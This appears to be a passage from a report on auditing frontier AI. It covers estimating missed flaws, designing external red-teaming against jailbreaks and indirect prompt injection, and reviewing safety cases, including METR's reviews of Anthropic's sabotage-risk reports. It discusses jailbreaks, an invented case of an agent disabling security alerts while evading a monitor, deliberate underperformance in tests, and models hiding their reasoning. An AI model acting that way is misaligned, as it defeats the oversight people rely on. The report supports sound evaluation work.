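If each reviewer finds the flaw with probability p, all n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.3, four reviewers all miss the flaw with probability 0.7^4, or 0.24, so at least one finds it with probability 0.76. Each additional reviewer raises that probability by less than the one before. The second adds 21 percentage points, the fourth adds 10 and the eighth adds between 2 and 3.

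### When reviewers miss the same flaws

The formula is usually too optimistic, because reviewers tend to miss the same things. People with the same training look in the same places, and people who use the same AI model to read transcripts all depend on what it flags. Some flaws are also hard to find, even for reviewers who have nothing in common.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. In both columns, each reviewer notices 30 percent of the flaws on average. In the last column, all the reviewers are blind to the same 40 percent of the flaws, and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing each remaining flaw.

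| Reviewers | Found if misses are independent | Found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 56% |
| 8 | 94% | 60% |

With the shared blind spot, adding a fifth reviewer of the same kind to the first four would raise the share of flaws found by only 2 percentage points. A fifth reviewer with a different background, who noticed 30 percent of the flaws inside the blind spot and 30 percent of those outside it, would raise it by 13 points.

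Real auditors also gain less from pooling their audits than the formula predicts. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors looking for planted flaws averaged 21.9 percent alone and 33.9 percent when the researchers pooled two audits. The formula gives 39 percent for two.

A second review might add especially little if the auditor uses an AI model from the same family as the system being audited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) analyzes a hypothetical outside firm that does this. For most kinds of fault that the audited side has missed, the firm has only an 8.9 percent chance of finding and reporting them. That figure follows from the paper's assumptions, not from any real audit.

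### The Lucent experiment on team size

The Lucent inspections, which showed how much individual reviewers differ, were part of an experiment on team size. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned each piece of code to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. They left out two teams of four because of the cost. The company normally used one team of four. Reviewers first read the code alone, then met to agree on a list of defects.

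The table compares each arrangement with one team of two. "No clear difference" means that any difference was not statistically significant.

| Arrangement | Inspections | Defects found | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 7 | Fewer | Fewer |
| One team of two | 26 | – | – |
| One team of four | 13 | No clear difference | More |
| Two teams of one | 23 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
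| Two teams of two | 19 | No clear difference | More |

Team size alone had no clear effect on delay. The median time from the request for an inspection to the meeting was about 10 working days. In some inspections with two teams, the code's author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team began. With two-person teams, this doubled the median to 20 days and didn't increase the number of defects found, so the researchers dropped the arrangement after four inspections.

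Four reviewers did no better than two, which is puzzling. Reading alone, individuals in the larger teams found as many defects as those in the smaller teams, and reviewers rarely found the same ones, so four people should have found nearly twice as many as two. Porter and colleagues observed that larger teams rejected more of their members' issues in meetings, perhaps including some real defects. Larger teams also found no more new defects in their meetings than smaller teams did.

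The experiment may also have been too small to detect a benefit. The researchers' simulations had suggested that it could detect small differences, but they assumed at least 53 defects per thousand lines. Reviewers found a median of 12, or three to four in a typical piece of code. Unless reviewers missed more than three quarters of the defects, the experiment was less sensitive than planned. The result is decent evidence that four reviewers don't find twice as many defects as two, but weak evidence that they find no more.

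About 30 percent of the defects first came up in the meetings. However, *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a summary of this line of research, describes an experiment in which some reviewers held a meeting while others spent that time searching again alone. The second search found more defects than the meeting, but also more false alarms. Auditors can therefore work separately without necessarily losing much.

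#### Are two reviewers enough?

Many software teams ask for two reviewers. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, consider two an appropriate number, partly because of the Lucent results. They also point out that only two of the four people on Michael Fagan's original inspection team had the main job of finding defects. The other two were the author and a moderator.

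Using more reviewers for security-critical changes can make sense even if two are enough for ordinary code. If each reviewer has only a 10 percent chance of noticing a subtle vulnerability, two independent reviewers have a 19 percent chance of catching it and four have a 34 percent chance. That 15-point increase may justify the two additional reviewers if a miss would be a disaster. The Lucent comparison counted all defects equally, so it can't show whether larger teams found more of the severe ones.

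Serious flaws in AI systems are probably more like subtle vulnerabilities than ordinary bugs. This is a reason to use more than two auditors, if the additional ones have different training and use different tools.

### Estimating what remains from overlap

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many animals live in a forest, can also estimate how many flaws an audit missed. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If most do, the population is probably small. The method works for flaws if two reviewers search separately and then compare their lists.

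Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 flaws, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all flaws. If 10 is half, there are 20 in total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Even if every assumption behind it holds, a standard approximation puts the total anywhere from the 16 already found to about 25.

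The method assumes that both reviewers examined the same system, worked independently and reported only real flaws. It also assumes that each reviewer was equally likely to find any of the flaws. A violation can push the estimate in either direction:

- **Too low:** The reviewers share information or blind spots, or some flaws are much easier to find than others.
- **Too high:** The reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw, or report false alarms that the other reviewer doesn't share.

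#### Why easy flaws cause trouble

If some flaws are easy to find, both reviewers will find them. The large overlap makes it look as though few flaws remain, even though the reviewers may have missed nearly all the hard ones.

El-Emam and Laitenberger measured this effect by simulating thousands of two-person reviews of documents with 30 defects. They got the best results from a version of the formula devised by Chapman:

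estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the two reviewers found, and m is the number both found. For the example above, the formula gives 19.4.

In one simulated case, 20 of the 30 defects were easy to notice and 10 were hard. Each reviewer noticed an easy defect 72 percent of the time and a hard one 8 percent of the time. Together the reviewers found about 20 defects on average, and Chapman's formula typically estimated the total at 22. By that estimate they had missed 2 defects, but they had actually missed about 10.

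The formula did even worse when every defect was very hard to notice. If each reviewer had only a 3 percent chance of noticing any given defect, the typical estimate was 2 defects when there were actually 30. Auditors who find almost nothing can't use this method to tell a safe system from one whose flaws are well hidden.

The original formula also fails when the reviewers have no findings in common, because it divides by zero. At Lucent, Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture and gave up on it, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects. Chapman's formula still produces a number then, but it may mean little. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to AI tools reviewing a document, with 12 findings on one side and none on the other. The estimated total was 12, which would mean that nothing was left to find.

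### Planting flaws to measure the detection rate

Another way to estimate what remains is to plant flaws before the review and see how many the reviewers find. These are called seeded flaws. Suppose someone plants 10, and the reviewers find 6 of them along with 9 real flaws. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found 60 percent of the real flaws too:

estimated real flaws = 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15

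About 6 real flaws therefore remain, but ten planted flaws are too few for a precise estimate. Finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26 to 88 percent, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 10 and 34.

Seeding avoids the need for two independent teams, but it works only if planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to work by Mills in 1972 and reports a later objection that seeded defects are much easier to find. In the example, if reviewers find 60 percent of the planted flaws but only 30 percent of the real ones, there are 30 real flaws, not the estimated 15. Flaws designed to defeat the auditors, like those in the sandbagging game, may instead be harder to find than natural ones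 and make an audit look worse than it is.

One remedy is to reuse real mistakes. Briand and colleagues worked with documents in which researchers had put back defects from the documents' development. A developer could similarly undo some past fixes in a copy of its monitoring system. These flaws would be realistic, but they may still be easier to find than undiscovered ones, because someone has already found each of them once.

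### How accurate the estimates have been

Briand and colleagues checked capture-recapture estimates against the truth using eight requirements documents with known defects, 15 to 29 in each. Six to eight software professionals, working separately, had reviewed each document. The researchers combined these reviewers into every possible team of two, three and so on, and calculated what each team would have estimated.

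With two reviewers, the simple formula had a median error of −45 percent, so it would typically have estimated 11 defects in a document with 20. With three reviewers, the equivalent method was still 34 percent too low. The researchers considered errors above 20 percent too large for practical use, and concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers.

For four or more reviewers, they recommend the jackknife, which allows some flaws to be harder to find than others. Suppose k reviewers find D different flaws, and f of those appear on only one reviewer's list. In its simplest form, the jackknife estimate is:

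estimated total = D + f × (k − 1) ÷ k

If four reviewers find 20 flaws and 8 of these appear on only one list, the jackknife estimate of the total number of flaws is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. A large number of flaws found by only one reviewer suggests that there are others nobody found. With four or five reviewers, the jackknife's median error was low, but individual estimates still varied a lot.

Estimates from two reviewers are usually 45 percent too low. When Briand and colleagues scaled them all up to correct for this, the variance roughly tripled. Estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, and those that had been nearly right became too high.

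Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used naturally occurring defects from a student project, and the estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field still needed practical experience with these methods.

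A quicker method, which takes only a few minutes, is to ask the reviewers how much they think they missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero. This means guesses were about as likely to be too high as too low, so a single guess may still be far off. Asking is still useful, because it's important for the client to know if an auditor thinks they probably missed most of the flaws.

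### Applying these methods to an AI audit

External auditors of frontier AI systems do not appear to have published any capture-recapture or seeded-flaw estimates of what they missed. Auditing games use planted flaws, but they measure how well auditors do on models built for the game, not how much a particular real audit missed.

Someone who can afford four auditors could try capture-recapture by splitting them into two teams that have the same scope, access and deadline but do not confer. At Lucent, splitting a team of four this way made no clear difference to the number of defects found. Developer staff would have to avoid passing hints between the teams, and the teams should use different AI tools if possible. Each auditor should also make a separate list before talking to a teammate, so that the jackknife can be applied to the four lists.

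#### Deciding when two findings are the same

The estimate depends heavily on which findings count as the same. In the example with 12 and 10 flaws, 6 matches give an estimated total of 20. A stricter rule that produces only 4 matches gives 30, and a looser one that produces 8 gives 15. The client should set the rule before the audit starts and have someone outside both teams apply it.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether AI models could rediscover known software bugs. It counted a report as a match only if the report identified the right location, root cause, trigger and plausible impact. People judged the matches because keyword matching couldn't reliably distinguish the right bug from another one in the same file.

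This rule would work for monitoring software, but a model's tendency to deceive has no location in that sense. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a rule that suits behaviour better, which counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not address it. If two teams describe different conversations in which a model lies about its work, and one fix would deal with both, they have found the same flaw.

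Only confirmed, substantive findings should count toward the estimate, and many audits will have too few of them for it to be useful. Adding superficial findings would increase the count, but the estimate would then mostly measure how well the teams find easy flaws. An audit with three substantive findings should report how many of them both teams found and leave out the estimate.

#### Planting behaviours without the auditors' knowledge

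An outside organiser could also train a few unwanted behaviours into a copy of the model and restore old faults in a copy of the monitoring system. The auditors would know that some flaws might be planted, but neither they nor the staff who answer their questions would know which ones or how many. The organiser would reveal the planted flaws only after the auditors had submitted their findings. Training in a new behaviour can change other behaviour, so the auditors would then need to confirm their remaining findings on the original model.

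#### Using the estimate

The client should decide in advance how low the estimated detection rate must be to justify more review. El-Emam and Laitenberger tested two thresholds for software, repeating an inspection if its estimated rate was below 57 percent, the average in a review of published studies, or below 70 percent. An inspection that found 16 of an estimated 20 flaws has a rate of 80 percent and would pass both. But capture-recapture often overestimates the detection rate, so a low estimate is a better reason to keep looking than a high one is to stop.

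When auditors test a model on a long series of tasks, it may be easier to estimate the chance that the next task reveals a new kind of failure. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. If 10 kinds have each appeared once in 2,000 tasks, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if testers check it after every task and stop when it is low enough. This chance reflects how often new kinds of failure would occur, not how bad they would be, so a catastrophic failure that happens once in a million tasks would barely affect it.

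Any of these estimates becomes more useful if someone checks it against later events. Over the following year, the developer could record every serious flaw found through incidents, user reports or other audits, and check whether it was present in the audited version and within the audit's scope. If an audit estimated that 4 flaws remained and 9 such flaws have since been found, the estimate was too low, which is a reason to trust the next one less. Porter and colleagues considered such tracking the most accurate way to measure a detection rate in software, although some defects may never be found. Tracking is harder for AI models, because a developer may replace a model before its rarer flaws appear.

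## Designing external red-teaming that finds serious weaknesses

When outsiders attack a safeguard and fail, either the safeguard is strong or the attackers were weak. Readers can tell which only if the exercise was well designed and well reported, and there is little agreement on how to do either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that red-teaming exercises have no settled scope, structure or assessment criteria, and that some may be more for show than for reducing risk.

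### Agreeing on the harm

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting by asking what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. The answers help the developer choose testers and give them hypotheses to check.

The organisers also need to decide what counts as success. If any misbehaviour counts, even a rude reply, the exercise will probably produce many superficial findings. Anthropic set a much harder goal when it tested a system of classifiers, which are separate AI models that watch a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company was looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly all harmful requests in a field. An amateur attempting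 a complex and dangerous project would need many reliable answers, so a method that works once is much less worrying. Anthropic therefore gave testers ten forbidden questions and tied their pay to how many they got the chatbot to answer.

The developer and the testers should also agree on what is off limits and who may keep the findings. A working attack is dangerous in itself, so they need to control who sees it.

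### Recruiting and briefing

The choice of experts to recruit depends on the harms being tested for. OpenAI prioritized areas such as natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, a language model, while misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3, which makes images.

OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks and more specific ones when it wants to test a known threat. A narrow briefing may prevent testers from finding unexpected problems, such as GPT-4o sometimes imitating the user's own voice, which was discovered during red-teaming.

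The wording of a briefing can also affect how many attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted briefings from five real exercises and gave them to an AI attacker, which used the same method each time against five models. Across 20,812 usable attempts, attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the briefing included examples and 14.4 percent when it didn't. The success rate was lower when the briefing formally defined the harm, at 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent when it didn't.

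These differences may have other causes, because the five original briefings differed in many ways besides whether they included examples. Feffer and colleagues did deliberately vary how precisely the briefing named the harm. Naming a specific harm instead of a broad category lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5 percent, but raised it for psychological harm from 20.7 to 22.7 percent. No single level of detail was best, so an organiser might give some testers a broad briefing and others a narrow one. Human testers may respond differently from an AI attacker, but a short list of findings could still partly result from a poor briefing.

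### Testing by government teams

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described how government teams from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two exercises, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers work on later versions of the classifiers.

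| Exercise | What the testers knew | Versions they saw | Period | What they found and what changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users | The system's architecture, partly from early access | An early version and the released one | July 2025 | Two new security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day |
| UK AISI on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Internal policies and the monitors' written reasoning; some safeguards could be turned off | Successive prototypes | May to August 2025 | More than a dozen reports, leading to changes in product settings, policy enforcement and monitoring |
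| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers | Design documents, known weaknesses and live classifier scores | Several, before and after release | About a year | A range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks; Anthropic patched some and redesigned the system after one |

These teams had much more access than a customer would, and both companies say this made the testing more effective. UK AISI also met with OpenAI's staff about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to help UK AISI follow up on its findings.

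### Judging severity

The two flaws CAISI found show that a quick judgement of severity can be badly wrong. At first, the team thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. On further analysis, members with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents found a way to combine them with a weakness in the AI itself. The full attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

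Severity also depends on whether anyone would notice the attack. OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts so that UK AISI could work efficiently. By the end of the exercise, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. UK AISI thought a real attacker would probably have attracted attention and eventually lost the account. The jailbreaks were still weaknesses, but less urgent than ones an attacker could develop unnoticed.

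Getting a model to give a forbidden answer doesn't prove that the answer is dangerous. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cautions that its measure of how often a model complies doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Someone who knows the field has to check both before calling the finding serious.

### Fixing and retesting

A developer can block the exact attack in a report while leaving the underlying weakness in place. In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic instead changed the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. A retest should therefore repeat the original attack and give testers time to look for a way around the fix.

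Repeating an attack once is not enough to show that a weakness has been fixed, because many attacks work only some of the time. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition to hijack AI agents through material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. When the researchers repeated successful attacks against the same models, many failed. Even if nobody has fixed anything, an attack that works half the time has a 50 percent chance of failing one retest, but only about a 3 percent chance of failing five in a row.

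Developers can also save old attacks and try them on new models. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't show how long a skilled team would need to find a new jailbreak.

A developer that retests a strong model only with old attacks that beat weak ones will probably get a reassuring result whether or not the model is safe. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a relatively weak model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust one. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time.

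### Bounties, crowds, experts and governments

The table compares four ways an organiser can recruit attackers. The comparison is partly a judgement based on published exercises, because none of them compared all four on the same system.

| Design | Tends to find | Tends to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Many varied attacks | Flaws that the prize rules don't reward or that require inside knowledge | Prizes, and staff time to sort reports |
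| Crowd of generalists | Common failures, and differences between models | Complex attacks, and technical harms that the testers can't judge | Pay or prizes, a testing platform and scoring |
| Small expert team | Subtle flaws in its own field | Problems outside that field | Days or weeks of specialists' time |
| Government team with inside knowledge | Complex flaws across the whole system, including in classified areas | Harms outside its remit | Months of specialists' time and a lot of help from the developer's engineers |

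Anthropic tested its classifiers by offering a bounty of up to $15,000 to 405 people, whom it invited through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Nobody got all ten questions answered in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and no one got more than six answered in a similar level of detail to that model.

One report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a mistake in how it had installed the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though the distinction would have mattered little to someone misusing the model. The scope of a bounty should include the software around the safeguard, because attackers will look for flaws there too.

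The government teams later found universal jailbreaks against versions of the same defence. The prototype in the bounty refused many more requests than later versions did, so it may have been harder to break. The results are therefore weak evidence that a few insiders are better than hundreds of outsiders. Anthropic sees the two designs as complementary, with bounties producing many diverse reports and expert teams finding subtler problems.

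The entrants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed were closer to a crowd of generalists, since people with any level of experience could enter. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the cost of running the competition. But not every successful attack revealed a new flaw, since one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

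A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Of the five groups of attacks that worked most widely, four each came from a single person. A crowd may therefore be useful mainly for finding a few very good testers, whom the developer could then hire for a longer exercise with better access.

These competitions are now held regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, reports that this one ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week bounty on agent software already in use, which should show more about real products than simulated scenarios can.

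Small expert teams can find serious weaknesses quickly. In a three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lack the necessary data or expertise in classified areas, so government teams may have an advantage there.

None of these exercises shows how much the testers' backgrounds matter, because different people attacked different systems under different rules.

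### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, but the effort required has varied widely. An expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak one model using a publicly known weakness. Developing a new attack on another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. An audit limited to one hour could have missed that jailbreak and made the second model look secure.

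The same model can also be strong in one area and weak in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Xander Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. Such differences help explain why a developer can report strong safeguards while people on social media post harmful answers from the same model. Davies calls time to break a "pretty rough metric", but it is much more informative than reporting only that nobody succeeded.

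A simple model shows how much a failed attempt can tell you. Suppose testers have the same chance of breaking a safeguard in every hour they work, and need T hours on average. Then:

chance of no break after h hours = e^(−h/T)

If testers take an average of 7 hours to break a system, the chance that they find nothing is 87 percent after one hour and 5 percent after 21 hours. A team that finds nothing in h hours can be 95 percent confident that the average time to break is more than about h/3 hours. Thirty unsuccessful hours would therefore support a claim that testers of similar skill with similar access would need more than 10 hours on average.

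Real attackers learn as they go, so their chance of success changes over time. This matters especially when many people share the work. Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers in the Anthropic bounty spent about 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. If every hour were equally useful, even the lowest figure would imply that a break takes more than 1,000 hours on average. But 4,720 hours is only about 12 for each person invited. If a skilled person needs 40 hours to learn the system well enough to find an attack, hundreds of people who each spend 12 hours may never find it.

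### Reporting the effort

A report should give enough information to judge the attackers as well as the safeguard. The entries below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | The released version, with all safeguards on |
| Goal | Detailed answers to at least 8 of 10 forbidden questions |
| Testers | Four people, two of whom had broken similar safeguards |
| Inside knowledge | Design documents, but no live scores |
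| Effort | 120 hours, 30 per person |
| Time to first serious finding | 46 hours |
| Success rate | 6 of 240 full attempts, or 2.5 percent, all using one weakness |
| Out of bounds | Staff accounts and languages other than English |
| Detection | Alarms during 5 of the 6 successful attempts |
| Retest after the fix | The original attack failed 20 times out of 20; another 30 hours found nothing new |

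If the testers never succeed, the time to first finding should read "more than 120 hours", not "none".

A report that gives a success rate should clearly define what counts as an attempt. In the public competition, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The success rate was 3.2 percent for all attempts and 12.8 percent for submissions. A model with a low success rate can still have a serious problem. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 worked, yet attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. A report should therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

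Feffer and colleagues would include the instructions in the report, or at least a description of them if the exact wording could help an attacker. The exercises they reviewed gave testers between thirty minutes and two weeks, so the report should also state the time limit.

Developers can publish all this without revealing how any attack works. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give the hours or number of attempts behind the government tests, and the institutes did not give them in their announcements either. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, both refer readers to the companies' articles. Those articles show that the teams found serious weaknesses, but not how much work it took to find each one.

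## Reviewing a developer's safety case or risk report

Red-teamers can show that a safeguard fails, but a developer's decision to use or release a model usually rests on an argument that combines test results with claims about training, monitoring and staff. Reviewers of a safety case or risk report examine that argument. They may never run the model, so they depend mostly on careful reading and on getting answers to their questions.

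### The steps of a review

Take an invented example. A developer claims that if its coding agent tried to switch off the company's security alerts, the chance that it would succeed unnoticed is below 1 in 1,000. Staff told the agent to switch off the alerts in 100 tests, and it succeeded in two. In separate trials, a monitor that reads the agent's sessions caught 96 of 100 attempts. The developer multiplies the two failure rates:

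chance of succeeding unnoticed = 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250

The reviewer starts by listing every claim the argument depends on, including any the developer left unstated. Here the developer states that the agent rarely succeeds and that the monitor rarely misses an attempt. The argument also depends on the monitor reading every session and on staff using the same agent that was tested.

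Next, the reviewer traces each claim to the original evidence. The monitor's settings show that it reads only a random half of the sessions. The test logs show that the agent had 30 minutes for each attempt, although agents at the company often work for hours.

Checking the stated claims won't reveal hazards the developer never considered, so the reviewer has to search for those separately. For example, the developer's argument doesn't cover the possibility that the agent could persuade an employee to switch off the alerts, or bury the change in a large software update that staff approve without reading closely.

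The reviewer also asks whether the conclusion would follow if all the evidence were correct. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the monitor is as good at catching successful attempts as unsuccessful ones. But an agent skilled enough to switch off the alerts may also be better at hiding what it did.

The last step is to work out whether the conclusion would survive if one piece of the argument failed.

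| What is wrong | Chance of succeeding unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08% |
| The monitor reads only half the sessions | 1% |
| With more time, the agent succeeds in half its attempts | 2% |
| Both | 26% |

Either mistake would invalidate the developer's figure of 1 in 1,000. A more modest claim, that the chance is below 5 percent, would still hold if only one of the mistakes had been made, but not if both had. The reviewer should therefore ask whether both could have the same cause. For example, an agent that deliberately did badly in the tests might also be trying to evade the monitor.

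*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of "defeaters", which are reasons the argument may fail. One is that an AI may use strategies no human would think of, so comparing its abilities with a person's could understate the risk. This would invalidate a case that relied only on the model being incapable of harm, but it weakens this case less because it relies heavily on controls around the model.

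Reviewers can also look for known kinds of reasoning error. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* and found that logical fallacies were common and that the same kinds tended to recur. A reviewer could write a procedure for finding each kind, like the "scenarios" that helped people find defects in requirements documents.

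### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best public record of this kind of work. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model's own harmful actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) explained that it published its first report on this risk as practice for obligations it might later have under its safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out alongside that report, and Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR reviewed a second sabotage report in March 2026 and a section on automated research and development (R&D) in May.

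In each review, METR split the argument into claims. For each claim it asked whether the reasoning was sound, whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, and whether METR agreed.

| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated R&D section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models |
| Private material | Full report, internal review, sample test data, earlier evidence on autonomy | Full report, draft internal review | Staff survey questions, internal review, results of monitoring for faster research |
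| Questions | A checklist of assumptions, then five follow-up topics | More than two dozen | Correspondence about the survey, internal use of the model and its typical mistakes |
| Redactions | Small, and justified in METR's view | Five, all justified, though METR would relabel one | None to assess, but much of the evidence was unpublished |
| Objections in an earlier version | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
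| Objections in the last version | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| Conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

#### The pilot

A follow-up question produced the most useful result of the pilot. Anthropic relied partly on reading what its models write as they reason, but training can teach a model to make that reasoning look good. In its checklist, METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, among other assumptions, that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions.

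Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The finding weakened the claim that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning. METR still considered the risk low, mainly because the model's abilities were limited.

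METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. To check the company's checklist answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had managed only one interview by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that interview and the answers.

The redactions covered things like how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about some of the redacted passages. That seems a reasonable compromise, because readers who know a passage contains a computing estimate can at least see which claim depends on it.

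#### The Opus 4.6 sabotage report

Private answers both raised and eased METR's concerns during the second review. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power. METR learned that the scan had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. It then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The published score probably overstated the model's ability, which slightly reassured METR about that danger. But the problems also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

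One of METR's objections came from comparing the new report with the pilot. The pilot's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The new report omitted this condition, and METR wanted it restored. A reviewer who had never seen the pilot could easily have missed the omission.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant objections. One was that Anthropic's argument treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main possible source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that the report did not clearly state what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections about evaluation awareness and the lack of direct tests of hidden reasoning.

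METR (2026) published both versions of this review and recommends the first, because it describes the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Publishing both also lets readers see which of the problems Anthropic fixed.

### Why the third verdict was harsher

Both of the 2026 arguments used the survey of 16 employees, but its weakness mattered more in the second. In the sabotage report, the survey was the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, but Anthropic also relied on tests of the model's behaviour and on the company's security and monitoring. In the automated R&D section, the conclusion depended mainly on the model's lack of ability. Anthropic relied on the survey there because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests.

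By March, METR had also learned that five of the 16 employees surveyed had first given more worrying answers. Three had thought it likely that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and two had thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and then counted nobody as holding either view. METR objected that the follow-up might have pressured them, but graded the objection minor.

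For the next review, METR got the questionnaire itself. It found that the answer options were coarse and that some of the wording might have encouraged reassuring answers, including a table heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR could not have discovered either problem from Anthropic's summary of the results.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic treated full automation of AI research as the danger to rule out, but METR pointed out that progress could accelerate dangerously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of the research.

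METR's summary tables give the main conclusion the same marks in both 2026 reviews: significant issues with the reasoning, sufficient information, and agreement. Only the text of the reviews shows that METR thought one of the two arguments was inadequate to establish its conclusion and the other was not.

### A weak argument and an unsafe system

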